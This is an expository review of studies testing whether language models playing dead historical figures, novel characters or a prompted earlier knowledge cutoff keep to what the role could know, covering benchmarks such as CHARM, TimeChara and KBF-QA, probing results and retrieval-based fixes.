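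The researchers chose 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Marie Curie, Mark Twain and Elvis Presley. A model playing one of them had to name the US president with a given number ("Who was the 41st U.S. president?") or in a given year, from 30 years before the person's death to 30 years after it. The four models were GPT-4.1 nano, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. With no role, all four named the right president every time, so they had the knowledge that the roles were supposed to lack.

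### Abstaining, answering or both

Suppose someone asks a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, who the 41st president was. The answer is George H. W. Bush, who took office in 1989. The model might reply in character that it doesn't know, or it might name Bush. It might also mention Monroe's death and limited knowledge, then name Bush anyway.

The abstention rate is the share of replies in which the role refuses to answer or says it lacks the knowledge, and the answer rate is the share that name a president. A reply in which Monroe says he doesn't know and then names Bush counts towards both, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. Conditional accuracy is the share of correct answers among replies that contain no abstention. By default, the researchers expected a good simulation to answer every question about the years before the figure's death, abstain on every question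 about the years after it, and be as accurate as the model is without a role.

The table gives the abstention and answer rates for questions about presidents who served after the historical figure's death, and the model's accuracy in the role.

| Model | Abstention rate | Answer rate | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | 92.6% | slightly below 100% |
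| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | over 97% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | under 3% | over 97% | 92.0% |

Llama abstained about twice as often as Claude, but this did not make its roles more convincing. About 60% of its abstentions on questions about events after the figure's death still included an answer. Llama withheld a president's name in only about 6% of its replies, and Claude did so in about 7%.

In one such reply, Marie Curie does not know who the 46th president is, so she asks her husband Pierre, who died in 1906, and he tells her that it's Joe Biden. The model seems to have accounted for Curie's ignorance by inventing a way for her to find out. The reply is accurate about what Curie knew, but it still reveals the answer she was supposed not to know. GPT-4 did something similar in its story about Alice, who overhears the distance to the moon.

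GPT-4o mini sorted the replies, and its labels matched human ones for 96.3% of a sample of 162. Its instructions treat hedged answers inconsistently. A reply that adds "if I had to guess" counts as both abstaining and answering, while one that adds "if you must know, I believe" counts only as answering. Yet the paper's Monroe example has almost the same wording as the second reply and counts as both. The abstention rates, but not the answer rates, therefore depend a little on phrasing.

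The researchers also examined abstention rates around the year of death. Claude's rose gradually over the years after the death, and Llama's rose more modestly. Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano kept answering throughout. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models have no clear boundary, since a model that enforced one in the wrong year would still switch abruptly from answering to abstaining. But each point on their curves is an average over all the roles. If a model put Monroe's death four years late and Presley's three years early, and switched sharply in both cases, the average would still rise gradually. Distinguishing these explanations would require curves for individual roles.

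### Lower accuracy inside the role

The models also made mistakes in role that they did not make as themselves. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 92% for Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano. The drop can't be due only to questions beyond the role's knowledge, because accuracy also fell when the researchers repeated the test with six living people, including Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, who could have known every president on the list. So the role interfered with the models' recall without correctly limiting their answers to what the person could have known.

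A model playing Marilyn Monroe convincingly would name Eisenhower but be unable to name Bush. These models usually named both and occasionally got one wrong, which is roughly the opposite of what a user would want.

Some of the errors may be harmless. Real people do not know every president, and a faithful portrayal of Mahatma Gandhi might well be unable to name the 21st, but the researchers count any loss of accuracy as a fault. The loss may also have little to do with which role the model plays. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a name or a favourite colour in the prompt can lower accuracy too, and the presidents test had no comparison of that kind. *Concept Incongruence* also reports that Gemma lost more than ten percentage points when it played a role on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning rather than knowledge of dates.

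### Three steps to a correct refusal

To abstain at the right moment, a model has to get three things right. It must know when the event happened and when the person died, and it must compare the two dates. The researchers looked for each of these in the activations of Llama and Gemma, using probes that read off dates or whether someone is dead. (These are not the truth probes that Sturgeon and colleagues used on historical figures.)

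Some questions name the year of an event, but a question about the 41st president requires the model to supply the date itself. Bai and colleagues trained a probe to predict the year from the model's activations as it read questions about presidents' terms. Assigning a role raised the probe's typical error from 2.6 to 10.8 years for Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years for Gemma. The order of the years hardly changed, so the researchers describe the effect as a shift of the model's timeline rather than a scrambling of it, and they attribute the lost accuracy to this shift.

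Their second set of questions makes that explanation doubtful. They asked whether particular artworks had come out in particular years, and Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% without a role to 38.6% with one. Yet the probe's typical error for release dates grew by only 0.4 years, from 7.3 to 7.7. Gemma's probe error grew more, by 0.7 years, but its accuracy fell much less, from 93.0% to 81.8%. Llama's score with a role is also oddly low, since random guessing on these yes-or-no questions would score about 50%. The works in this part of the study seem to date from 1950 onwards, after many of the assigned figures had died. If a model playing Mark Twain says that a film did not come out in 1994, it may be staying in character, but its answer would be marked wrong if the film did come out that year.

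The models were less precise about the date of death. Asked directly, Llama gave the right year 84% of the time when playing the person and about 91% of the time otherwise. The researchers also trained a series of probes to distinguish dates equally far before and after a person's death, such as 1952 and 1972 for Monroe. The probes did worse as the gap narrowed, with or without a role. This fits their finding that Llama and Gemma represent time only roughly. Without a role, a probe could put release dates spread over 70 years in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect), but within most five-year periods the correlation was below 0.3.

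The evidence comparing role-play with ordinary questions is indirect. The researchers trained a probe on 1,000 dead and 1,000 living people to tell whether a person was dead or alive. It was right nearly 100% of the time when the prompt asked Llama for information about the person, but only about 85% of the time when the prompt told Llama to be the person. Llama's replies were also less accurate in the role. It always answered correctly when asked whether someone was dead or alive, but it was right 88.9% of the time when asked "Are you dead or alive?" while playing that person.

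The researchers take this as a sign that the role weakens the model's grasp of the character's death. But people who are talking are normally alive, so an actress playing Monroe would say that she was alive, and this test would score her as wrong. Some of the model's errors could therefore come from playing the role well. The model can also tell the dead from the living without comparing two dates, so the probe doesn't show whether that comparison fails.

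Models seem able to compare dates when asked. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, used only facts that the model had already dated correctly. GPT-4.1 put two twentieth-century events in the right order in every trial. The models were also more than 90% accurate on basic questions about whether something was chronologically possible, such as whether a president could have used a certain invention in office.

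Doing several steps at once was much harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia from a shuffled list and then sort them. It picked exactly the right names in 2% of trials without written reasoning and in 98% with it. The role-play test with presidents used the same model and asked for only the answer, so the model had little chance to work through the dates.

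Missing dates can't be the main reason why the roles rarely abstained. Llama could state the year of its role's death 84% of the time, and many of the questions contained the year of the event. If it had abstained whenever it had both dates and the event came after the death, its abstention rate would have been several times the actual 18.7%.

### Telling the model to check the date

The prompt is a more likely reason. It instructed the model to play the role and to "only output the answer to the questions". Replying, as Monroe, that she does not know arguably breaks the second instruction. The prompt did not instruct the model to treat her as unaware of later events.

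The researchers then made the prompt much more explicit. They gave the person's year of death and told the model to limit its knowledge to that point. The model had to check the year of the event, abstain if it came after the death, and answer correctly if it came before. Abstention on events after the death rose from 18.7% to 94.2% for Llama, from 0.7% to 68.0% for Gemma, from 9.6% to about 98% for Claude, and by 87 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano. The abstention rate also changed much more sharply around the year of death.

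This prompt still ended with the request to output only the answer, so that request does not prevent a model from abstaining when other instructions clearly call for it. But the new prompt added several things at once, including the date of death, a request for a comparison and instructions for what to do with the result. Since Llama could usually produce the date already, the explicit permission to abstain probably helped more than the date did. Gemma still answered about a third of the questions about events after the figure's death, even though its prompt included both the date and the rule.

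Claude's abstention rate overstates how well it kept to its characters' knowledge. It abstained in 98% of replies, but it still named a president in roughly 18%, down 75 points. At least 15% of its replies must therefore have claimed ignorance and also given the answer, even with explicit instructions. Such mixed replies almost disappeared for Llama.

Accuracy fell further under the stricter prompt, to 85.5% for Llama and 83.9% for Gemma. It dropped by 7.3 points for Claude and 13.7 for GPT-4.1 nano. Bai and colleagues suggest that deeper immersion in the role pulls the model's timeline further from the real one. That may be right, but the accuracy figures being compared don't cover quite the same mix of questions. Once a model abstains on most later presidents, its remaining answers are mostly about earlier ones, and a model playing a role may already have been more error-prone on those.

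### Smartphones and strangers in newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun the presidents test on models released in 2026. In the closest substitute, *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 20 characters classed as historical, such as Shakespeare, Confucius and Sherlock Holmes. They asked each character whether he or she knew about each of 30 modern things. In a separate conversation, they asked a question that took the thing for granted, such as what the character does when a smartphone battery dies. The model chose from five options, including "I cannot answer that question".

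GPT-4o said that the character did not know about the later event and then answered the question anyway in 65.0% of cases, compared with 41.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 4.5% for GPT-5.5. These figures exclude cases in which the model wrongly claimed that the character knew about the event. Even if all such errors in the study had occurred on these questions, GPT-5.5 would have failed on at most about 15% of them and Gemini on at most about 11%. The test is slightly unfair to the models because its historical characters include Rocky Balboa, a fictional boxer from a film series that began in 1976.

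That is a large improvement, but it disappears when the questions are about particular people. A model playing Shakespeare should abstain when asked who taught Beth Harmon to play chess, because she is the heroine of a recent television drama. On such questions, GPT-5.5 denied knowing the person and then answered anyway in 87.8% of cases, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 55.6%. A question about the 41st president is more like the Harmon question than the smartphone question, because it has a correct answer that the model knows, while the smartphone question has none. GPT-5.5 might therefore still identify George H. W. Bush when playing Monroe.

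GPT-4o's abstention rate on the question about Harmon rose from 10.4% to 80.6% when it was first asked, in the same conversation, whether Shakespeare knew her. Han and colleagues point out that the model may only have been staying consistent with its own "No". That consistency may be enough for someone who wants a convincing Shakespeare. The increase also fits the finding that models abstain far more often when something makes them consider the role's knowledge limit before they answer.

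Newer models can also be sensitive to prompt details unrelated to the knowledge limit. In Zhang's scenes of overheard speech, changing the prompt's layout, character description and wording raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's use of speech its character could not hear from zero to 21 percentage points above chance. Four of the other five proprietary models hardly changed. Results from a single prompt, like the one in the presidents test, may therefore be a poor guide to how some models would behave under another.

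### What people want from a dead character

All these scores assume that the role should not know about later events. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable, since a user who asks Monroe about a recent president may want her opinion of him and be disappointed by "I don't know." On that interpretation, the best model would always answer, and as accurately as it does without a role. Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano came close, falling short only in accuracy, while Claude and Llama followed neither interpretation consistently. The researchers suggest that a model could ask users which kind of answer they want.

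The prompt also doesn't specify when the conversation takes place. The Monroe who explains that she died in 1962 cannot be the living Monroe, who never knew the date of her death. She must be speaking from some kind of afterlife, and the prompt doesn't specify whether she can learn about later events there. A prompt that placed her in her dressing room in 1955 would set a clearer limit on her knowledge, as Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt for Darwin does.

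An exhibit at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library lets visitors talk with a life-sized digital Roosevelt. It received nearly 5,000 visitors in its first two weeks, in July 2026. According to *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre et al., 2026), a Roosevelt who refuses to discuss the present is dull, but one who improvises freely will mention things from after his death in 1919 and make up facts. The designers therefore had him answer by analogy. When a visitor asks about social media, for example, one language model picks a related theme from Roosevelt's time (reaching the public directly) and one of 108 prepared stories. The system then retrieves passages from his archive, and a second model generates Roosevelt's reply that newspapers were his "bully pulpit".

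This Roosevelt can draw the analogy only because the first model knows what social media is and passes on a note explaining the resemblance. The real Roosevelt would have had to ask what social media was. The character still seems to respect his limit, because he names no later technology except the one the visitor has just mentioned, and the leaked knowledge shows only in the choice of story. This design probably suits a museum visitor better than either a refusal or a lecture on the internet. Wang and colleagues offer it as a lesson from running the exhibit and did not compare it with the alternatives in a controlled test.

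## Fictional characters and facts they have not learned

The knowledge limit of a character in a novel moves as the story goes on, unlike that of a dead person. Harry Potter eventually marries Ginny Weasley, but he doesn't know this at age 11, in his first year at Hogwarts. If a reader who has just started the series asks a model playing 11-year-old Harry "Who is your wife?", the character should be baffled, because naming Ginny would spoil the ending.

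A character's knowledge is limited by time, world and perspective. Characters don't know what happens later in their own story, so Harry Potter can't describe his marriage while he is still at school. They don't know about other stories, so Hiccup, the young Viking in *How to Train Your Dragon*, can't know about Hogwarts. They also don't know everything that other characters in their own story know. Ron can describe Harry receiving an Invisibility Cloak on Christmas morning because he is in the room. Hermione lives in the same world at the same time, but she can't describe the moment because she isn't there. Perspective takes the most work to specify because it requires a record of who was present in every scene.

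### Early benchmarks

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models respect the limits that time and perspective place on a character's knowledge. It used 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, each placed at a particular moment in the story. The main comparison used a sample of 600 questions. The prompt told the model not to mention anything later than the chosen moment, but GPT-4o kept to the character's knowledge on only 46% of questions about the future, compared with 74% for scenes the character had missed and 90% for scenes the character had attended.

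Half of the sampled questions about the future mentioned the later event. One asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts. A model that answers as if this had happened has accepted a false premise, which is not quite the same as bringing in later knowledge. "Who is your wife?" is a better test of that, because the model has to supply Ginny's name.

Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, built a much larger set from film scripts and plays, with over 2,000 characters and 72,000 interviews. A quarter of the interviews are designed to lure characters out of their own world, for example by asking Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* about his friendship with Spock of *Star Trek*. Their method, RoleFact, splits a draft reply into single claims and checks each against the script. If the script doesn't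 support a claim, the system prompts the model several times to judge whether the claim fits the story, and keeps the claim if at least 60% of the answers are yes. With GPT-3.5, this raised the share of supported claims on the luring questions from 61% to 72%. In interviews about particular scenes, claims from later in the story fell from 26.5 to 14.7 per hundred replies.

*Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2024) introduces a third benchmark, RoleKE-Bench, which has 990 questions for nine characters. Half the questions contain a mistake that the character should correct, and half refer to something the character could not know. None of the 21 models tested responded with suitable doubt or refusal to more than 65% of the questions of the second kind.

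The scoring was strict. One question asks Martin Luther King Jr. whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Playing King, Llama 3 8B denied this but repeated the description of Van Rossum without expressing surprise. The researchers treat that as a failure, although the question itself had supplied the description. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's score on questions of this kind from 25% to 61%, so the low score was probably due partly to the original prompt not making clear what sort of reply the researchers wanted.

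### Recognising a limit and complying with it

A model playing a character may reveal knowledge the character lacks because it did not recognise the limit, or because it recognised the limit and answered anyway. Han and colleagues designed their benchmark, CHARM, to distinguish these failures. If a model playing Shakespeare denies knowing Beth Harmon but says who taught her chess, it has recognised the limit but not complied with it. If it claims to know her and then answers, it has not recognised the limit.

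The table gives the share of all 1,332 questions on which each failure occurred. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often the model chose the true fact when it did not abstain. It covers only questions about people the character had denied knowing.

| Model | Recognised the limit, answered anyway | Did not recognise the limit, answered | Answers giving the true fact |
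|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.1% | 8.9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 2.0% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.0% | 10.5% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.4% | 21.5% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.7% | 15.8% | 46% |

In all six models, failure to comply with the character's knowledge limit was more common than failure to recognise it. The ratio was about 17 to one in Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 to one in GPT-5.5, but less than two to one in Gemma and Qwen. The newest models now rarely misjudge what the character knows, and most of their remaining errors come from answering even when they recognise that the character would not know the answer.

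The last column matters because a wrong answer does not reveal the true fact. Each question had four options besides abstaining, so a model choosing among them at random would pick the true fact 25% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 11% of the time. Its characters mostly said something false, as when Darwin guessed that DNA is a learned society, but a rate so far below chance suggests that the model was avoiding the true answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually gave the true answer. To rule out lucky guesses, Han and colleagues asked both models about the same facts while they played the other person, such as Beth Harmon herself. GPT-5.5 was right again in 510 of 519 cases and Gemini in all 388.

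The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The right answer to "Do you know this person?" was always no, so a model that tended to answer no would seem to recognise every limit. The prompt for the second question asked for both "the correct answer" and the answer the character would give, which conflict when the character is Shakespeare and the question is about modern television. Some of the models may have given the correct answer because the prompt asked for it.

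Han and colleagues also chose their 40 characters from five cultural regions. The average rate at which models recognised a limit but still answered was 56% for Spanish characters, 49% for British and American ones, and 37% for Korean ones. They suggest that models are less able to withhold knowledge of well-documented figures. GPT-5.5 does not fit this explanation, because its rate was 39% for British and American characters and 50% for Korean ones.

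### Secrets in the model's own input

Computer games often give the model that writes a character's dialogue a secret, along with the instruction that the character doesn't know it. The game records who is in the room, who can hear whom and which languages each character speaks, and passes all of this to the model. Zhang tested this arrangement with 480 scenes, some of which involved overheard foreign speech.

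In one scene, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal town. Alex says that the glove is in the church, and the record marks his remark as inaudible to Mira. The model's answer is no when it is asked out of character whether Mira heard the remark, but when it is asked in character what she knows about the item, it replies, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church."

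Every scene has a twin in which only the hidden fact differs. In the twin of Mira's scene, the broom is in the stairwell. Zhang subtracts the share of replies that mention the twin's fact from the share that mention the scene's own fact, and calls the result net use. A lucky guess is equally likely to match either version, so guesses cancel out. Net use is 100 points if every character reveals the hidden fact and about zero if none uses it.

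Across 11 open-weight models of up to 40 billion parameters, net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character doesn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. It was still 50 points when the companion asked only what to do next, without asking for the secret. In other scenes with newly invented characters, net use was 61 points for actions the character couldn't see and 72 for private messages sent to someone else.

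The secret also affected what characters did. Four of the models had to choose, in character, between two places to search. Moving the hidden object to the other place without the character's knowledge raised the share of characters who looked there by 49 to 63 percentage points. A player would notice this even if the character never mentioned the object.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only proprietary model that used these secrets fairly often. It scored 26 points for foreign speech when the record only listed the languages the character spoke, but three points with more reasoning effort. Size alone does not explain the difference between open and proprietary models, because the large open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71 points on the same test.

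### How formatting changes the result

Zhang's results depend heavily on how the prompt presents the scene. Gemma-4-31B's net use of speech the character had not heard was 51 points in one format and close to zero in another, so Zhang swapped the features of the two formats one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene record raised Gemma's net use from zero to about 62 points, and from zero to 96 on a new set of scenes. The layout mattered much less for Qwen3.8-27B, but changing the description of the character raised its net use from nine to 68 points.

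Neither change alters what the character can hear. It is hard to say whether Gemma-4-31B can keep a secret, because it both succeeds and fails on the same scenes.

Adding a sentence that said the character does not speak the language lowered net use by 33 points, but six of the 11 models remained between 39 and 69. Adding a general rule that the character knows only what he could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but also made characters nine points less likely to pass on things they were allowed to know.

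The most successful instruction told the model to list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from the list. This cut net use by 65% on average and reduced the use of permitted information by only two points. Its success depended on the accuracy of the list. In 39% to 93% of cases, six models listed unheard speech as if the character had heard it, and their answers then repeated it. Written reasoning before the reply made little difference to most open-weight models, although Qwen3.8-27B's use of unheard speech fell from 73 to 18 points.

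Zhang suggests that models learned this habit from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what characters failed to notice. Models that wrote the character's line as the scene's author leaked only six points less than models told to be the character, which supports this. The explanation is plausible but doesn't account for the proprietary models, which were presumably trained on the same novels. Their post-training may have taught them to keep to a character's limits.

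### Why recall and refusal need separate scores

A model could avoid every leak by having its character say nothing. Zhang therefore also tests speech that the character can hear, which the proprietary models relayed about 99% of the time. CHARM has no such check, because abstaining is the right answer to all its questions about knowledge limits.

*Staying in Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores models both on answering when their character could know the answer and on declining when the character could not. Its benchmark, KBF-QA, has 4,386 multiple-choice questions from eight novels, including *Dracula*, *Treasure Island* and *Solaris*. In 2,442 of them, the character could know the answer at that point in the story, and the model should give it. In the other 1,944, the model should choose "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge."

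Two of the questions go to Dr Seward, who runs the asylum in *Dracula*. He followed his escaped patient Renfield to the grounds of a deserted house, so he should be able to say where Renfield went. But he should not be able to say whom his friend Lucy imitated in private, because she mentioned it only in her diary.

A Seward who refused everything would get 1,944 questions right, or 44%. None of the six existing methods that Tang and colleagues tested did as well. From their published scores, their overall accuracy works out at between 37% and 41%. By that measure, the best of these characters would be one who says nothing useful. The benchmark therefore combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are high:

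KBF = (*m* + *n*) / (*m*/*R* + *n*/*F*)

Here *R* is the accuracy on the *m* questions the character should answer and *F* is the accuracy on the *n* questions he should refuse. If *R* or *F* is zero, so is the score. With equal numbers of each kind of question, a character who refuses correctly 90% of the time but recalls only 10% of what he should know scores 18%, although his average accuracy is 50%.

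The refusal score still measures whether a model declines to answer, not whether it leaks knowledge its character lacks. When one system playing Seward was asked about Lucy, it chose Mr Swales, but the answer in her diary is Mina Harker. The wrong answer revealed nothing from the diary, yet the benchmark penalizes it as much as the correct one.

### Giving the model only what the character has witnessed

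If a model can't reliably withhold information in its prompt, the obvious remedy is to leave that information out. Zhang calls this the character view. The system uses its own record to remove what the character can't perceive and keeps what the character can still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across all the open-weight models and all four kinds of secret, net use fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters were just as willing to share what they did know. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then mentioned its visible part in only 32% of replies.

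A novel has no such record, so Tang and colleagues built a system called ReverieMem to make one. A language model divides the book into scenes and writes a first-person summary of each scene for every main character present, without seeing what happens later. It also extracts individual facts and labels each with the characters who could know it, because they took part, watched, or belong to an organisation in which it is public, or because it is common knowledge. In *A Study in Scarlet*, for example, Jefferson Hope follows two men to Euston Station. The system records that one of the men went there and labels this fact as known to the other, who travelled with him, and to Hope, who was watching.

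When somebody questions a character, the system looks up the character's scenes and then searches only the facts labeled for that character. If these don't support an answer, the prompt includes an instruction to say so. A separate store of speech patterns lets the character's speech vary with the situation. The table compares the system with others on KBF-QA, all using GPT-5 mini.

| Method | Recall | Refusal | KBF |
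|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| Simple search of the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9% |
| BookWorld, an earlier character system | 41.6% | 35.5% | 38.7% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3% |
| ReverieMem, labels ignored | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| ReverieMem, labels shuffled | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6% |

Searching the whole book nearly doubled recall but left the characters almost unable to refuse questions about facts they had not learned, because the search could, for example, retrieve Lucy's diary for Dr Seward. Ahn and colleagues had found the same problem with GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on questions about the future fell from 46.5% to 33.5% when it could search the novels freely. The last two rows show that ReverieMem's labels account for much of its performance, because the stored facts are the same in all three versions.

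The comparison favors ReverieMem, however, because it uses the same kind of label for who knows what that Tang and colleagues used to decide which questions a character should refuse. ReverieMem therefore had something close to an answer key, which the other systems lacked. The gain from 39% to 73% shows how much accurate labels can help, but Tang and colleagues checked the labels and questions themselves, and independent readers might disagree with some of their decisions about what a character knows.

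*RoleRAG* (Wang, Leung and Shen, 2025) takes a less strict approach. Its system builds a network of people, places and relationships from encyclopedia entries and novels. For each question, a language model identifies the things mentioned and judges whether the character would know about each one. If somebody asks an ancient figure about Apollo 11, the system tells the model playing him that the subject is outside his knowledge, and why. The paper reports fewer invented answers and better-informed characters than with four other methods.

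RoleRAG also merges the different names of one person, so that a search for Darth Vader also returns source material about Anakin Skywalker. This helps with recall, but it could give away a plot secret, since Luke Skywalker doesn't know for much of *Star Wars* that they are the same man. Preventing this would require labels like Tang's.

### Knowledge that a filter cannot reach

Zhang's character view worked perfectly because the secrets were arbitrary. No model has learned from its training data that a glove is in a church in an invented town, so removing that sentence from the prompt removes the knowledge. Filtering the prompt can't remove knowledge of Harry's marriage, because the model learned about Ginny Weasley in training and can mention her even if she isn't in the prompt.

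TimeChara tested this fairly directly by letting GPT-4o search the novels only up to the character's current moment, like a memory of events so far. Ahn and colleagues found that its score on questions about the future rose only from 46% to 51%.

An explicit warning helped far more, raising GPT-4o's score to 94.5%. In this version, the model first identifies which book and chapter a question refers to and whether that point lies ahead of the character. If it does, the prompt includes a warning to that effect and an instruction not to answer. The model still contains the information about whom Harry marries, but the first step establishes that Harry hasn't learned it yet. Explicit date checks similarly led models playing dead historical figures to abstain. The method depends on the first step being correct, though. GPT-3.5 reached only 47.5% with the same help, and GPT-4o's score on scenes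 the character had attended fell from 90% to 83% because it sometimes placed them at the wrong point in the story.

The warning also slightly lowered a second score, for how well GPT-4o portrayed its characters' personalities, from 6.26 to 6.02 out of seven. Ahn and colleagues think that the language model acting as judge gave higher scores to characters who talked freely, whether or not they should have known what they were saying. A developer who uses such ratings to choose a system could end up with one whose characters more often reveal things they shouldn't know.

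Removing the model's own knowledge of a story would not fully solve the problem either, because the character needs much of that knowledge. Sadeq and colleagues tried to suppress it by removing identifying names from their prompts. The share of supported claims on the luring questions fell from 72% to 56%, about as much as when they removed the script. Training a separate model for each stage of a character's life would be laborious, and Ahn and colleagues ruled it out because their benchmark has 219 different moments.

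The same difficulty applies to ReverieMem, whose characters still failed to refuse about 19% of the questions they should have refused. GPT-5 mini was very likely trained on *Dracula*, but with only a character profile it answered 36% of the questions that characters should be able to answer, so it seems to have memorized few of the details. A model that had memorized more of the novel might have more trouble playing Dr Seward, even with a perfectly labelled memory.

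### Whether limits fade in long conversations

Most of these tests consist of a single question, but people may talk to fictional characters for hours. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. A judge model scored the replies for style, staying in character and fit with the character's background. All three scores declined, and the replies grew more like those of the same model without a role. The decline was steeper when users wanted practical help, such as a recipe for shortbread, than when they asked the characters about themselves.

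If a model playing Lestat gradually goes back to answering as an assistant, it presumably also stops keeping to the limits of his knowledge. The study doesn't test this, because its background score measures whether a reply fits what the character is supposed to know, and none of its questions test whether he knows something he shouldn't.

The direct evidence covers only short conversations and is mixed. In four of the open-weight models Zhang tested, putting four neutral exchanges between the secret and the question made little difference to the use of unheard speech, hidden actions or private messages, but net use of speech in an unknown language rose from 43 to 58 points. On RoleKE-Bench, asking three earlier questions about things beyond the character's knowledge lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 58% to 54%. Qwen2 7B's score rose from 30% or less to 45%, perhaps because the earlier questions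 gave it practice. These results don't show what happens after a hundred rounds, which could be tested simply by asking the first-year Harry about his wife at intervals throughout a conversation of that length.

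## Models told that their knowledge ends at an earlier date

A model playing Marilyn Monroe or Harry Potter has to imitate a character while keeping to what that character knows. A model given an earlier cutoff date in its prompt has no character to imitate, but it has to answer as it would have if its training data had ended on that date. Failures are easier to interpret in this case because the limit is a date, so evaluators don't have to judge whether a character witnessed a particular scene or whether Monroe can know about events after her death.

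Researchers can also compare a model's pretended ignorance with real ignorance, because every model lacks information about events after its training data ends. They can't make this comparison when a model plays Darwin, because they can't ask him about DNA. Some researchers have trained models entirely on old text, so those models have no later knowledge to suppress.

### Facts, word meanings and consequences

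*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tests prompted cutoffs on questions whose answers have changed over the years. Gao and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o that their memory ended on the last day of a certain year, and that they must assume they had learned nothing after that. Of the questions, 675 ask directly about a fact, such as who the US president is. Another 303 ask for the meaning of a word. For example, with an early enough cutoff, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The other 689 depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention.

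The models succeeded on about 82.5% of the direct facts, 70% of the word meanings and only 19.2% of the questions that depended on an unmentioned event. The figure for word meanings is generous because the researchers counted a success whenever the cutoff moved the model's definition even slightly closer to the old meaning relative to the new one, as measured by a program that scores similarity. A definition that changed at random would pass about half the time.

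The question about the Tokyo Olympics shows why the last group is so hard. A model with a cutoff of 2018 should answer 2020. To do so, it has to recognise that the Games took place a year late because of the pandemic, which came after the cutoff. It then has to use the four-year cycle and the 2016 Games to work out what people in 2018 expected. The question gives no hint of these steps. For a direct question about COVID-19, the model only has to compare one date with the cutoff.

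Other questions in this group are closer to real forecasting. In one, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2021 has to predict how Nvidia's shares will do in 2023. The expected answer is gradual growth, because the boom that followed ChatGPT had not happened by 2021.

Reasoning models did much better on these questions. With the same cutoff instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% and OpenAI's o3 on 47.8%, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14.4% for GPT-4o. On direct facts, which don't require such a chain of steps, the reasoning models did only slightly better.

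### Restating the date before answering

Asai and colleagues looked for a prompt that would help models without special training. They had the model restate its cutoff in one sentence, recall relevant facts with their years in another, and then answer. They tested this on the causal questions from Gao and colleagues and on a new set of 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. With the cutoff set zero to nine years before each event, the model had to say whether an event of that name had ever occurred.

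| Added to the cutoff instruction | Historical events, Llama 3.3 70B | Causal questions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.0% | 50.5% |
| Think step by step | 82.2% | 25.1% |
| Make a plan, then solve | 75.5% | 31.7% |
| Restate the cutoff | 81.6% | 64.6% |
| Recall dated facts | 78.2% | 55.1% |
| Restate the cutoff, then recall dated facts | 89.5% | 66.4% |

The rise from 72.0% to 89.5% is limited evidence that the extra sentences help the model apply the cutoff. The cutoff was never later than the event, so the right answer was always no, and a model that denied every battle would have scored 100%. Including events from before the cutoff would show whether the extra sentences help the model distinguish earlier events from later ones or only make it deny more battles. The gain on the causal questions is better evidence because those questions offer four options.

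Telling GPT-4o to think step by step halved its success on the causal questions. Asai and colleagues suggest that this kind of reasoning brings up later facts the model is supposed to ignore. In one of their examples, the model had to say when YouTube's Partner Program launched, given a cutoff of 2005, so the right option was "never launched". Thinking step by step, the model wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and started the program in 2007, and it chose 2007.

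Some answers scored as correct also reveal later knowledge. In one version of the YouTube question, the model wrote that YouTube "had not introduced a Partner Program" as of 2004, and then chose the right option. YouTube did not exist in 2004, so a model whose memory ended there would not have recognised the name. In one reply to a question about whether bitcoin was legal tender in El Salvador, with a cutoff of 2021, the model gave the date in June 2021 when the legislature voted for it, said it had no information about events that late, and answered no. The benchmark scored this as correct because it counts only the final answer.

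Restating the cutoff doesn't always make a model follow it either. When asked to define "flash mob" with a cutoff of 2003, the model wrote that its knowledge stopped before 2003 and then gave the full modern definition.

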